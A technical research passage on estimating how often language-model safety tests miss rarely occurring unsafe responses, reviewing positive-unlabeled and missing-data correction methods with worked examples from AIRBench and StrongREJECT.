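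Finite-retry labels reveal only the product of e(x) and q_N(x), so developers cannot check the order condition from these labels alone. According to Kumagai and colleagues, methods that rely on such assumptions can perform drastically worse when the assumptions are false.

### Too few failures to learn from

Everything so far concerns bias, the gap between q_k and q_N that would remain even with unlimited training prompts. Real training sets are limited, and if failures are rare, the sets may contain too few positive examples to estimate even q_k. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give an example in which the probability of an unsafe response is one in a million and the budget is ten responses per prompt. They warn that a classifier fitted to such data can miss the risk altogether. If all 5,694 AIRBench prompts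 had that failure probability, ten runs of each would have about a 94% chance of producing no positive labels.

Scarcity is already a problem at much higher failure rates. On AIRBench, the classifier for Gemma had 1,059 input features but only 84 failing prompts. With so few positives, a flexible model can easily fit wording that the failing prompts share by chance. One of the StrongREJECT tests had only two hidden failures among 309 prompts. The top tenth of the ranking contained one of them, which Broadwater and Broadwater report as about five times the average rate. One more or one fewer failure in that tenth would have changed the figure to ten times or zero, and they caution that the result is difficult to interpret.

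Adding more prompts fixes the scarcity of positive labels but not their bias. Suppose that one kind of prompt has p = 0.001 and another has p = 0.0001, and that the classifier can tell them apart. With 100 prompts of each kind and five runs per prompt, there is a 58% chance that neither kind has a single positive label, which leaves no basis for ranking one above the other. With 100,000 prompts of each kind, there would be about 500 positives among the first and 50 among the second, so the order would be clear. But the scores would still be about 0.005 and 0.0005, far below the 0.63 and 0.10 chances of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

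Changing the loss function does not add the missing examples. Developers often give rare positives extra weight in training. If each positive counts w times as much as a negative, the best prediction changes from q to wq/(wq + 1 − q). This keeps predictions in the same order but moves the cutoff, so a weight of about 290 would make a cutoff of 0.5 behave like the cutoff of 0.0035 above. But the weight also multiplies the influence of each accidental positive, including any false alarm by the judge. Training directly for a high AUC, which Kumagai and colleagues recommend for data with few positives, avoids choosing a cutoff, but the classifier still has to learn from the same 84 prompts.

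## Can a single constant miss rate correct the classifier?

A single constant miss rate can correct the total number of failing prompts and lower the classifier's cutoff, but it doesn't change the ranking, and prompts that rarely fail still get scores that are far too low. The standard corrections in positive-unlabeled (PU) learning all rely on such a constant. They assume every failing prompt is equally likely to show a failure in testing, but five runs catch 97% of prompts that fail half the time and only 5% of prompts that fail one time in a hundred.

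### Dividing the score by the label frequency

We call a prompt positive (y = 1) if it fails at least once in some large number of runs N, and we assume that every label of 1 is right. The label frequency c is the share of positives that have a label of 1. Elkan and Noto (2008) gave the best-known correction in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so every positive has the same chance c of being labelled, whatever its features x. This is the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, describe it as a coin toss. A learner that asks about a positive example gets the label only if the coin lands heads, and the chance of heads is the same for every positive.

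The correction starts from the same product as before, the chance of being positive times the detection probability:

Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) · Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

Under SCAR the last factor is c. Dividing by it gives

Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / c.

The classifier trained on finite-retry labels estimates Pr(s = 1 | x), and dividing its score by c gives the probability that the prompt is positive. If c is 0.5, a score of 0.2 becomes a probability of 0.4. Elkan and Noto point out that an accurate original score can't exceed c, because the corrected probability would be above 1. The usual cutoff of 0.5 on the corrected score is the same as a cutoff of 0.5c on the original score.

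They also use the formula to reweight the training data. Each unlabelled example enters twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1 − w. The weight is the chance that an example with score g is positive even though it has no label:

w = (1 − c)/c · g/(1 − g).

With c = 0.5 and g = 0.2, w is 0.25. Elkan and Noto tested the correction on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points that they generated, labelling a random 20% of the positives. They estimated c as 0.193 from only 20 labelled points, and the corrected classifier closely matched one trained on the true labels wherever both classes were common. SCAR held in this test because they chose the labelled points at random.

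### Correcting the loss instead

Other methods build the correction into the training loss. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the average loss, or risk, that a classifier would have on the true labels:

R = π R_p⁺ + (1 − π) R_n⁻

Here π is the share of positives, R_p⁺ is the average loss on positives when the correct answer is "positive", and R_n⁻ is the average loss on negatives when the correct answer is "negative". The second term is the difficulty, since nobody has a sample of confirmed negatives. But the full set of prompts is a mixture of positives and negatives. If a developer treats all of them as negative, the average loss is

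R_u⁻ = π R_p⁻ + (1 − π) R_n⁻,

where R_p⁻ is the average loss from treating the positives as negative. Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives the unbiased PU risk, which du Plessis and colleagues had introduced a few years earlier:

R = π R_p⁺ + R_u⁻ − π R_p⁻

A developer can estimate both R_p terms from the labelled positives if these are representative of all positives, which is again the SCAR assumption. Finite-retry labels come from a single set of prompts, so R_u⁻ must be averaged over every prompt, including those labelled 1.

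The difference R_u⁻ − π R_p⁻ represents a loss on negatives, which can't be below zero, but an estimate of it from a limited sample can be. A flexible network can drive this estimate down by memorising the labelled positives. Kiryo and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with hundreds of times more parameters than labelled examples to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The training risk went negative, while the risk on new digits was higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on far fewer digits with true labels. Their non-negative version, nnPU, replaces the difference with zero whenever it is negative, which stopped the overfitting. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative estimator for data with few positives, some of them hard to separate from negatives. These conditions are closer to those in safety testing.

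Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat the problem as one of random label errors. In their model, every true positive has the same chance of getting the wrong label, and so does every true negative, though the two chances can differ. They construct a corrected loss whose expected value, averaged over these errors, equals the loss on the true label. For finite-retry labels, the chance of error is 1 − c for positives and, if the judge makes no false alarms, 0 for negatives. The loss on a prompt labelled 0 then stays as it was. For a prompt labelled 1, it becomes

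(1/c) · loss(positive) − (1/c − 1) · loss(negative),

where loss(positive) is the loss if the right answer is "positive", and loss(negative) the loss if it is "negative". When c is 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1. Each labelled positive then stands for two positives, one of which is somewhere among the 0s, where the classifier gets a penalty for recognising it. The negative weight cancels that penalty.

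These methods are versions of one correction. Prompts labelled 1 make up a share cπ of the data, and each has a weight of 1/c in the corrected loss, so their total weight in the average over the whole set is π, and that average is the unbiased PU risk. With log loss, if a share q of similar prompts is labelled 1 and q is no larger than c, the prediction that minimises this risk is q/c, which is Elkan and Noto's formula. The methods can behave differently on limited data, and Natarajan and colleagues' method can also allow for false alarms, but all of them require c to be the same for every positive.

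Most PU methods are based on the same assumption, SCAR, according to the survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018). *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a standard assumption.

### Estimating the constant

The label frequency c is the share of prompts labelled 1 divided by π, the share of positives, so knowing either c or π gives the other. The labels alone cannot determine either. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that a missing label can mean that positives are rare or that few positives are labelled. Suppose that one prompt in five is labelled 1, whatever its features. Every prompt could be positive with a c of 0.2, or one in five could be positive with a c of 1. Both cases produce the same data, so collecting more prompts would not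 distinguish them.

Determining c requires a further assumption. A common one is that certain features guarantee that a prompt is positive, so the share labelled 1 among prompts with those features is exactly c. The strongest version, according to Bekker and colleagues, is that positives and negatives never overlap. The weakest, called irreducibility, is that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) cautions that researchers generally cannot test such conditions directly on unlabelled data.

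Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that, without π or a further assumption, no method can guarantee an error rate close to that of the best available classifier, even under SCAR. The best possible guarantee is the best classifier's error rate multiplied by the ratio of the larger class's share to the smaller class's share. If failure within 150 runs defines a positive, AIRBench has 27% positives for Qwen and 5% for Gemma, so the multipliers are about 2.7 and 19.

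Elkan and Noto estimate c from the classifier's own scores, preferably as the average score of held-out examples labelled 1, or alternatively as the highest score in the held-out set. The average works if the features of every labelled example guarantee that it is positive. If they leave some doubt, the scores fall below c, so the estimate of c is too low and the estimate of π is too high. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a method by du Plessis and colleagues that removes a similar overestimate of π.

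Kiryo and colleagues assume π is known, but they also tested what happens when it is wrong by up to 20%. On the handwritten digits, larger errors did more harm, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On some other datasets, a value slightly above the truth worked best. A tester who used the share of 1s in the five-run labels as π would be off by much more than 20%. That share is 13.5% for Qwen, half the true value, and 1.5% for Gemma, less than a third of the true value.

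Several labels per example can replace some of these assumptions. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that one noisy label per example is not enough to recover the true labels, but three are enough when there are two classes. Five retries produce five outcomes, but the finite-retry label reduces them to one.

The most direct way to find c is to run some prompts many more times. Broadwater and Broadwater did this for all of AIRBench. For Qwen, five runs caught 764 of the 1,554 failing prompts, so c is about 0.49. For Gemma, five runs caught 76 of 290, so c is about 0.26. These counts leave out the few prompts that failed only in the five-run round.

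A value of c measured in one test may not hold in another. Correcting Gemma's 84 failing prompts with Qwen's value would give an estimate of about 171, but the long round found 290. On StrongREJECT, c was 0.68 (34/50) for Qwen without a safety prompt and 0.50 (8/16) with one. c also depends on N, because a longer reference test finds rarer failures, and five runs catch a smaller share of those.

### Frequent and rare failures

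With finite retries, a prompt's chance of being labeled positive depends on how often it fails. If it fails with probability p on each run, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k after k runs. Suppose half of the positives have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, and the classifier can tell these halves apart. Nearly all prompts in both halves would fail at least once in 1,000 runs, so the correct score for each half is about 1. The table shows what the correction does to labels from five runs.

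| | Half with p = 0.5 | Half with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score (share caught) | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Score divided by the true c, 0.51 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Score divided by Elkan and Noto's estimate of c, 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct score | 1 | 1 |

Even with the true c, the corrected score for the first half is an impossible probability, and the score for the second half is a tenth of what it should be. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) warns of this kind of bias when a method ignores that the chance of a label depends on the features.

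The other versions of the correction fail in the same way. Elkan and Noto's reweighting gives an unlabelled prompt from the frequent half a weight of about 30 as a positive, though a weight should never exceed 1, and gives one from the rare half a weight of 0.05. With the corrected log loss, the risk on the frequent half falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1, even with unlimited data. On the rare half, the risk is lowest at a prediction of 0.10.

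The cause is a biased sample of positives. Bekker and Davis write the density of labelled positives at x as e(x)/c times the density of all positives. The two halves are the same size here, but 95% of the labelled positives come from the frequent half.

This bias also inflates the estimate of c. Elkan and Noto's method averages the scores of the labelled prompts, and since nearly all of these fail half the time, it gives 0.92 instead of 0.51. Using the highest score instead gives 0.97. A method that looks for a region where prompts are certain to be positive also overestimates c, because the prompts that most obviously fail are the easiest to catch. The estimated miss rate is close to zero, so the correction does almost nothing.

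nnPU avoids the error in one ideal case, where the features separate positives from negatives perfectly and the developer knows π. The correct classifier then brings both parts of the non-negative risk to zero, the lowest possible value, however much the miss rate varies. This holds for a bounded loss such as the sigmoid loss that Kiryo and colleagues use. Mansouri and Ben-David prove a related result for perfectly separable data. Their learner works without knowing π but needs more labelled positives when some kinds are hard to catch. AIRBench is far from this ideal case. When the classifier ranked the Qwen prompts with five clean runs, fewer than half of even the top tenth failed in the long round.

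The constant also works if the classifier cannot distinguish the frequent half from the rare half. Every positive then gets a score of 0.51, and dividing by c gives 1. SCAR allows p to vary between positives as long as the features carry no information about the chance of being caught. The correction therefore gets less accurate as the features carry more information about how often each failing prompt fails.

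On AIRBench, p certainly varies. If every positive had failed at Qwen's average rate of 28%, five runs would have caught about 80% of them, but they caught only 49%. At Gemma's average of 12%, five runs would have caught nearly half, but they caught only 26%. This variation matters only if it is related to the features. It probably is, since the wide differences between topics in Larsen's study suggest that topic alone partly predicts how consistently a model fails.

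A developer who has run a sample of prompts many times can check the assumption by calculating c for each topic. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) addresses the same question for data without such a sample.

### What the constant still gets right

The errors in the two-group example cancel in the total. The corrected scores of 1.9 and 0.10 average to 1, which is the correct share of positives. This is true in general, because the average corrected score is the share of prompts labelled 1 divided by c, which equals π by definition. But the errors cancel only if the developer leaves impossible scores unchanged. Cutting 1.9 to 1 would lower the average to 0.55 and leave almost half of the failing prompts out of the count.

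The count is correct only with the true c, though. With Elkan and Noto's estimate of 0.92, it would also be only 55% of the true number. A tester could measure c by running a random sample of prompts many times, but that sample would also show the share of failing prompts directly, so the correction adds little.

Lowering the cutoff helps, but only to a limited extent. For labels from five runs, the constant correction lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 for Qwen and 0.13 for Gemma. If the features determine p, a prompt's failure rate per run, the classifier then flags prompts with p above 5.5% for Qwen and 2.8% for Gemma, compared with 13% under the original cutoff. But a prompt is more likely than not to fail within 150 runs if p is above about 0.46%. Flagging all such prompts would require a cutoff of 0.023, about a tenth of Qwen's corrected cutoff.

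Natarajan and colleagues show that a developer can get the same shift by weighting the training errors. For Qwen, a mistake on a prompt labelled 1 would count about 3 times as much as a mistake on a prompt labelled 0, and for Gemma it would count 6.6 times as much. They suggest tuning this weight by cross-validation when the error rates are unknown. On finite-retry data, ordinary held-out labels also contain missed failures, so the validation labels would have to come from longer tests.

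Dividing every score by the same number cannot change their order, so the AUC and the list of prompts in the top tenth stay the same. In the earlier example, labels from three runs ranked group B, where a few prompts fail often, above group A, where every prompt fails rarely. If the groups are equally large and deployment means 100 runs, c is 0.107, and dividing by it raises A's score from 0.030 to 0.28 and B's from 0.044 to 0.41. The total is now right, but B still ranks first, and its score, which was nearly correct, is now eight times too high. Fixing the order would take a separate detection probability for each group. Dividing A's score by 0.047 and B's by 0.875 gives the correct scores of 0.63 and 0.05.

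## Can the correction let the miss rate differ between prompts?

The correction can let the miss rate differ between prompts if the developer knows the detection probability of each failing prompt. Weighting every observed failure by the inverse of that probability removes the bias. With retries, though, the detection probability depends on the failure probability p, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. Methods that estimate both from the labels need assumptions that finite-retry labels don't meet. Even correct weights can be so large that one or two failures determine the result.

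### Three labelling mechanisms

Bekker and colleagues sort PU data by what determines whether a positive gets its label. Under SCAR, every positive has the same chance of being labeled. Under "selected at random" (SAR), the chance can vary, but only with the features x. In all other cases, called "selected not at random", the chance depends on how likely the example is to be positive, even among examples with the same features.

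If the features determine p, prompts with the same features have the same p and therefore the same detection probability, so finite-retry labels are SAR. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) describes a close parallel in car manufacturing. Engineers declare a part critical if it cracks during a fatigue test, but a part that survives might have cracked in a longer test. Parts under higher stress are more likely to crack during the test, so they are overrepresented among the parts declared critical.

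If the features don't fully determine p, the labels are not selected at random. Among prompts with the same features, those that fail often are more likely to be labeled 1. This is probably true of AIRBench, where the features left much of the variation in p unexplained.

The weighting below can still work in that case, with e(x) as the share of positives with features x that the test catches. But the average p no longer determines this share. In group B of the earlier example, three runs catch 87.5% of the prompts that can fail, but calculating the share from the group's average p would give only 7.3%.

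When the features do determine p, retries also fit the special case of SAR that He and colleagues rely on, which Bekker and Davis call the probabilistic gap assumption. Some methods use this assumption to find "reliable negatives", which are unlabelled examples that score below every labelled one. This is risky with retries because a prompt with p = 0.001 scores 0.005 after five runs and could easily end up among the reliable negatives. The same prompt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

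### Weighting each failure by its detection probability

Bekker and colleagues generalise the corrected loss from the previous section by giving each prompt its own detection probability e instead of the constant c. A labelled prompt stands for 1/e positives on average, so it counts 1/e times as a positive, and a copy of it enters as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, which is below zero. The weighted risk is

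R̂ = (1/n) Σ [ s · ( L₁/e + (1 − 1/e) · L₀ ) + (1 − s) · L₀ ],

where L₁ is the loss on a prompt if the right answer is "positive" and L₀ is the loss if it is "negative".

The proof that this is unbiased takes one line. A positive gets a 1 with probability e and a 0 with probability 1 − e, so its expected term is

e · ( L₁/e + (1 − 1/e) · L₀ ) + (1 − e) · L₀ = L₁ + (e − 1) · L₀ + (1 − e) · L₀ = L₁.

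A negative always gets the label 0, so its term is L₀. In both cases this is the loss on the true label, so the expected value of R̂ is the true risk.

In the previous section's example, half of the positives had p = 0.5 and half had p = 0.01, and dividing by one constant gave scores of 1.9 and 0.10. If the correction uses a separate detection probability for each half, a failure counts 1.03 times in the first half and 20.4 times in the second. Both corrected scores are then 1, the correct value.

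If the developer uses an estimate ê instead of the true e, a positive's expected term becomes (e/ê) · L₁ + (1 − e/ê) · L₀. The bias, which is the true risk minus the expected estimate, is

(1/n) Σ y · (1 − e/ê) · (L₁ − L₀).

Only positives (y = 1) contribute to the bias, so a wrong ê for a prompt that never fails adds none. For the others, the bias depends on the ratio of e to ê. If the true value is 0.005 and the estimate is 0.010, the correction restores only half of each positive. The same error of half a percentage point would hardly matter at e = 0.9. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *PUe* that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero.

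### The weights depend on what the classifier should predict

For a prompt that can fail, e = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the developer needs p to calculate the weight. But a developer who knows p can calculate the chance of at least one failure in N deployed runs as 1 − (1 − p)^N, without the correction.

Not every PU problem has this circularity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of a hospital with a protocol for which patients to test. Anyone who knows the protocol can work out how likely a patient is to be tested without knowing who is ill. A safety test also has a protocol, which is to run every prompt k times, but the chance of catching a failure depends on p as well.

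The developer could try to get p from the classifier's own score. If the features determine p, inverting the score gives p and therefore e, but it also gives the deployment probability, so the developer doesn't need the weights. If the features don't determine p, inverting the score gives the wrong e, as in group B.

As a partial solution, a developer could rerun only the prompts that failed and estimate p for each, because the weighted risk uses e only for labelled examples, as Coudray and colleagues stress. For Gemma on AIRBench, running the 84 failing prompts 150 more times each would take 12,600 runs, compared with 854,100 for the whole benchmark. But 8 of those 84 prompts passed all 150 runs of the long round, so their estimated p would be zero and their weight infinite.

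### Large weights on very few failures

Suppose 100 prompts each have p = 0.001, and a prompt counts as positive if it would fail within 10,000 runs, as nearly all of these would. With five retries, e is about 0.005, so each prompt labeled 1 gets a weight of about 200. There is a 61% chance that none of the prompts is labeled 1, which makes the weighted count of positives zero, and a 30% chance that exactly one is, which makes it about 200. The estimate is right on average, but it can never be close to 100 because it changes in steps of about 200.

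The classifier learns that these prompts are safe if none of them is labeled unsafe. If only one is, the correction counts it 200 times, so the classifier learns from the wording of that single prompt. A false alarm by the judge would also be counted 200 times.

In general, the weighted count for one positive has a variance of (1 − e)/e. After five runs, this is 0.03 for p = 0.5, 19 for p = 0.01 and 199 for p = 0.001. Bekker and colleagues bound how far the weighted risk can stray from the true risk, but their bound does not include e. Their proof uses the range of the ordinary loss, while the weighted loss can vary far more. For a loss that counts errors, Coudray and colleagues put the weighted loss's range at 2/e − 1, which is about 400 when e is 0.005.

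Their own bound shows the cost. It concerns the excess risk, which is how much more often the trained classifier errs than the best possible one. Up to a constant, the expected excess is at most

√( V / (n · e_min) ),

where n is the number of training examples, e_min is the lowest detection probability and V measures the complexity of the classifier. A faster rate holds when the classes are clearly separated, but it also depends on n · e_min. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the lowest detection probability is 0.005, the same guarantee takes 200 times as many prompts as it would with complete labels.

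With retries, the detection probability e can be as low as k/N, where k is the number of runs per prompt in the training data and N is the number in deployment. For the n = 5,694 AIRBench prompts, with five runs each and 10,000 in deployment, n · e_min is about 3. Detection probabilities in real data would usually be higher than this worst case, since many failures are frequent. But the bound assumes that the developer knows e exactly, and Coudray and colleagues leave open what happens when e is an estimate.

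### Learning the detection probability from the same labels

Several methods train two models together, one for y(x), the chance that a prompt is positive, and one for e(x). Weng and Engelhard (2026) explain in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that this is hard because the labels determine only the product of the two. Multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged, and so does swapping them. Each method therefore adds an assumption to choose between the possible pairs.

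**Separate features.** Bekker and colleagues assume that e depends only on a known subset of the features. Their method, SAR-EM, uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the chance that each unlabelled example is positive, given the current models:

y(1 − e) / (1 − ye).

The second step retrains both models with these chances as weights. The tests used eight datasets with four added artificial features that set e between 0.2 and 0.8. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better overall than methods that assume a constant e, and it usually recovered e accurately.

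Bekker and Davis point out in their earlier paper that a model with e = 1 everywhere fits the labels perfectly. To avoid this solution, they shrink the estimated e at each step. They also show that learning is possible if, among examples with the same e, some features guarantee that an example is positive. For instance, a web page with a "buy" button is commercial whatever tags the labeller saw.

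Retries don't provide this separation. If the features determine p, prompts with the same e also have the same p and the same chance of being positive. The classifier then has nothing left to learn within such a group, and there is no way to tell whether positives there are rare or just hard to catch.

Weng and Engelhard tested the effect of removing this restriction on 4,000 simulated patients with four features. Two features determined who had a condition, and the other two determined how soon it was diagnosed. When e could use only the two that affected diagnosis timing, SAR-EM reached an AUC of 0.90, as good as training on the true labels. When e could use all four, its model learned to recognise the condition itself, and the average AUC fell to 0.57, well below the 0.81 of an ordinary logistic regression that treated every unlabelled patient as healthy.

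Retries are closer to another of Weng and Engelhard's simulations, in which patients at higher risk also tended to be diagnosed earlier. The unrestricted version did better there, with an AUC of 0.79, but ordinary logistic regression beat it with 0.86. The restricted version again reached 0.90, but a safety tester cannot apply its restriction. Weng and Engelhard had the same problem with real medical records, where they could not say which of 256 abstract features affected the time to diagnosis. The AIRBench classifier uses an embedding with 1,024 such features. For these cases, they recommend modelling the time to diagnosis. The equivalent for a safety test is to model the retries.

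**Logistic curves.** *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* lets both models use every feature but requires each to be a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of a weighted sum of the features. The paper proves that the labels then determine the two curves, but not which is y and which is e. To tell them apart, it assumes that the coefficients of y are larger in total than those of e.

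As a simple case with retries, suppose that k = 1 and p is a logistic function of the features. The chance of a label is then p, and the product of two logistic curves matches it when one of them approaches 1 everywhere. This would mean that the test missed nothing if the flat curve is e, or that every prompt is unsafe if it is y. Under the rule about coefficients, it would be y, because the flat curve's intercept grows without limit.

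The theorem also doesn't give the deployment volume. The labels are the same whether the developer cares about 100 deployed runs or 10,000, so a method that uses only the labels and features has to return the same y for both.

Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, keep the two logistic curves but call the condition on the coefficients impossible to verify in practice. Instead, for each labelled example, their method picks the most similar unlabelled example as a "spy" and presumes it to be positive. It adds any other unlabelled example that looks at least as likely to be positive as one of the spies. It then estimates e from how many of these presumed positives have labels, updates the classifier and repeats.

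Their tests resemble retries in one important way, because in three of the four labelling schemes e rose with the score that determined the class. In each of these schemes, with 30% of positives labelled, the method clearly beat training on the raw labels on 19 or 20 of the 20 datasets. But because e rose with the class probability, the chance of being labelled already ranked the examples in the right order. Balanced accuracy, the measure used, depends on the cutoff, so much of the gain probably came from a better cutoff.

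On safety data, many of the spies would be wrong. Even in the top tenth of the AIRBench ranking, only 7.1% of Gemma's prompts with five clean runs failed in the long round. The spies would also resemble the prompts that fail often, because those prompts supply most of the labels.

**A fixed relation between e and y.** *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues) proves that assuming the scores put prompts in the right order is not enough to determine e. If a prompt's score is 0.05, its chance of being positive could be the square root of that score (0.22), the cube root (0.37) or the tenth root (0.74), and each choice keeps the prompts in the same order. The paper gives two stronger assumptions that do determine e.

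One assumption is that the features determine the class with certainty. A positive example's score then equals e, so dividing it by e gives 1. The other assumption is that e is proportional to y and some examples are certain to be positive. Then y is the square root of the score divided by the highest score. The table shows both corrections applied to labels from five runs, where the highest score is 0.97.

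| Failure probability p | Score | y if the class is certain | y if e is proportional to y | True chance of failing in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.22 | almost 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.10 |

Under the certainty assumption, every prompt with a score above zero counts as unsafe, which includes nearly all prompts when a model samples its responses. The proportional version improves on the raw scores, but its estimates are still far too low for rare failures. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the true chance hardly changes while e drops from 0.97 to 0.05, so the two are far from proportional.

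The choice of assumption can greatly affect the error rate. In one experiment by Gerych and colleagues, e was proportional to y and the classes overlapped. On the Adult dataset, the classifier that relied on certainty misclassified 75% of examples, while the one that relied on proportionality misclassified 25%.

### Methods from 2026

Wang and colleagues take the share of positives, π, as known. They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so an error that makes every ê too low by the same factor cancels out. To estimate e, they train a network to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples, with a penalty that keeps it from memorising which examples are labelled. Combined with nnPU, the correction raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's data.

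With finite-retry labels, such a network would learn q_k, the chance of a 1, which equals e only where every prompt is positive. With three retries, a failure in group A should count about 19 times as much as one in group B, but the network's estimates would make it count only 1.5 times as much. This exactly offsets B's higher share of 1s, so both groups would get the same score. If the groups are equally large, knowing π would make that score 0.34, although 63% of A's prompts and 5% of B's fail within 100 runs.

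Kumagai and colleagues avoid modelling e. Their method needs a confidence score for each labelled example, ideally the probability that an example with those features is positive. Dividing that probability by the chance that such an example is labelled gives the inverse of e. The score doesn't have to be exact, because any score that orders examples the same way as the true probability still leads to the best ranking.

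A tester might use the share of failed runs as this confidence. If the features determine p, a precise measurement of that share puts prompts in the right order, but so does an ordinary classifier trained on the labels. If the features don't determine p, the order can be wrong. For example, group B has a higher average failure rate (0.025) than group A (0.01), even though far more of A's prompts fail within 100 runs. The method would need the share of similar prompts that fail in deployment, and measuring that takes much longer tests.

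### Measuring the detection probability separately

A developer can avoid the circularity by estimating e from data other than the labels. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) does this with health records, where the label is a diagnosis code and a laboratory assay shows who has the disease. The paper estimates the chance of a recorded diagnosis among participants with either a code or a positive assay, then uses that estimate to find undiagnosed cases.

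The paper also distinguishes the probability that anyone with those features is positive, which is the score divided by e, from the probability for a participant with those features but no diagnosis. The second probability is lower and equals Elkan and Noto's weight for unlabelled examples, with e in place of their constant c.

A developer who wants to know which clean prompts to run again needs this second probability. After three clean runs, a group A prompt has a 62% chance of failing within 100 runs in total, while a group B prompt has a less than 1% chance.

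A long test of a random sample of prompts is the equivalent of the assay for retries. It works even when the features do not determine p, because the developer can directly observe what share of each kind of failing prompt the short test catches. But the sample needs enough failing prompts to show how that share varies. If a developer had run 500 random AIRBench prompts 150 times each on Gemma, about 25 would have failed, and five runs would have caught only about seven of them.

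## Do methods for data missing not at random help?

Methods for data missing not at random (MNAR) do not help when every prompt gets the same number of runs, because they need known negatives, which clean runs never provide. Related methods help when some prompts are run more often than others, as long as testers record how many runs each prompt got and why.

### Three kinds of missing data

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made some values missing. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) applies Rubin's three classes of missing data to labels. Labels are missing completely at random if the cause has nothing to do with the data. They are missing at random (MAR) if the features explain which ones are missing, as when doctors tend to skip poor-quality scans. Otherwise they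 are missing not at random (MNAR), as when doctors label the sick patients first. A developer can train on the labelled examples alone in the first two cases, but also has to model why labels are missing in the third.

Finite-retry labels fit this form if we treat a 1 as a known class and a 0 as a missing one. A prompt that can fail gets its label with probability e, the detection probability, and a prompt that cannot fail never gets one. Whether the label is missing therefore depends on the class itself, even among prompts with the same features, so the labels are MNAR. Bekker and colleagues point out that this is true of every PU problem, including those where all positives are equally likely to get a label.

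If every prompt gets five runs, the sixth outcome is missing completely at random, because the tester stops at five whatever that outcome would have been. The MNAR problem arises only when the tester replaces the outcomes with a verdict on the prompt's class.

### What the standard remedies need

James Heckman developed selection models in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which economists can observe only for people with jobs. One equation predicts who has a job, another predicts the wage, and the model uses the correlation between their errors to correct for the ways workers differ from everyone else. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) separates the features for selection from the features for prediction. The model works best if at least one feature affects selection but not the outcome. With a fixed number of retries there is no such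 feature, because whether a failure shows up depends only on p and luck. The second equation would also have no variation to fit, since every observed label is a 1.

Inverse-probability weighting, as Sportisse and colleagues use it, needs labelled examples of every class. It weights an example of class y by 1/φ_y, where φ_y is the chance that such an example is labelled. For prompts that cannot fail, φ is zero, so none of them enters the weighted sum. That leaves only the loss on positives, which a classifier can minimise by calling every prompt unsafe. Bekker and colleagues avoid this with the negative weights described in the previous section.

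Sportisse and colleagues prove that the data determine φ if a label's absence depends only on the class. With two classes, the labelled examples show the distribution of features in each class. The unlabelled examples are a mixture of the same two distributions, so the developer can work out the proportions. With finite-retry labels, the distribution for negatives is unknown, so the developer again has to estimate the label frequency c. The assumption also becomes SCAR, because it gives every failing prompt the same chance of a label.

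Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, avoid modelling the missing labels directly. They work with images, where people are more willing to tag a Chihuahua than a leatherback turtle. Their training objective divides the predicted probability of an example's label by the average predicted probability of that class over the whole dataset. If every label is a 1, the objective is

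Σ log( h(x) / average h ), summed over the labelled prompts.

Multiplying h by a constant leaves this unchanged, and the best h is proportional to the share of similar prompts labelled 1. An ordinary classifier trained on the finite-retry labels already learns that share, so both would rank prompts in the same order.

### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model's predictions. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, use one to estimate the share of each class. For the share of positives, it is the average over all examples of

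m(x) + (r/φ_y) · (y − m(x)),

where m(x) is the predicted chance that the example is positive and r is 1 if its label is known and 0 if not. The first term is the prediction. The second uses the prediction errors on labelled examples, weighted to represent everyone, to correct it.

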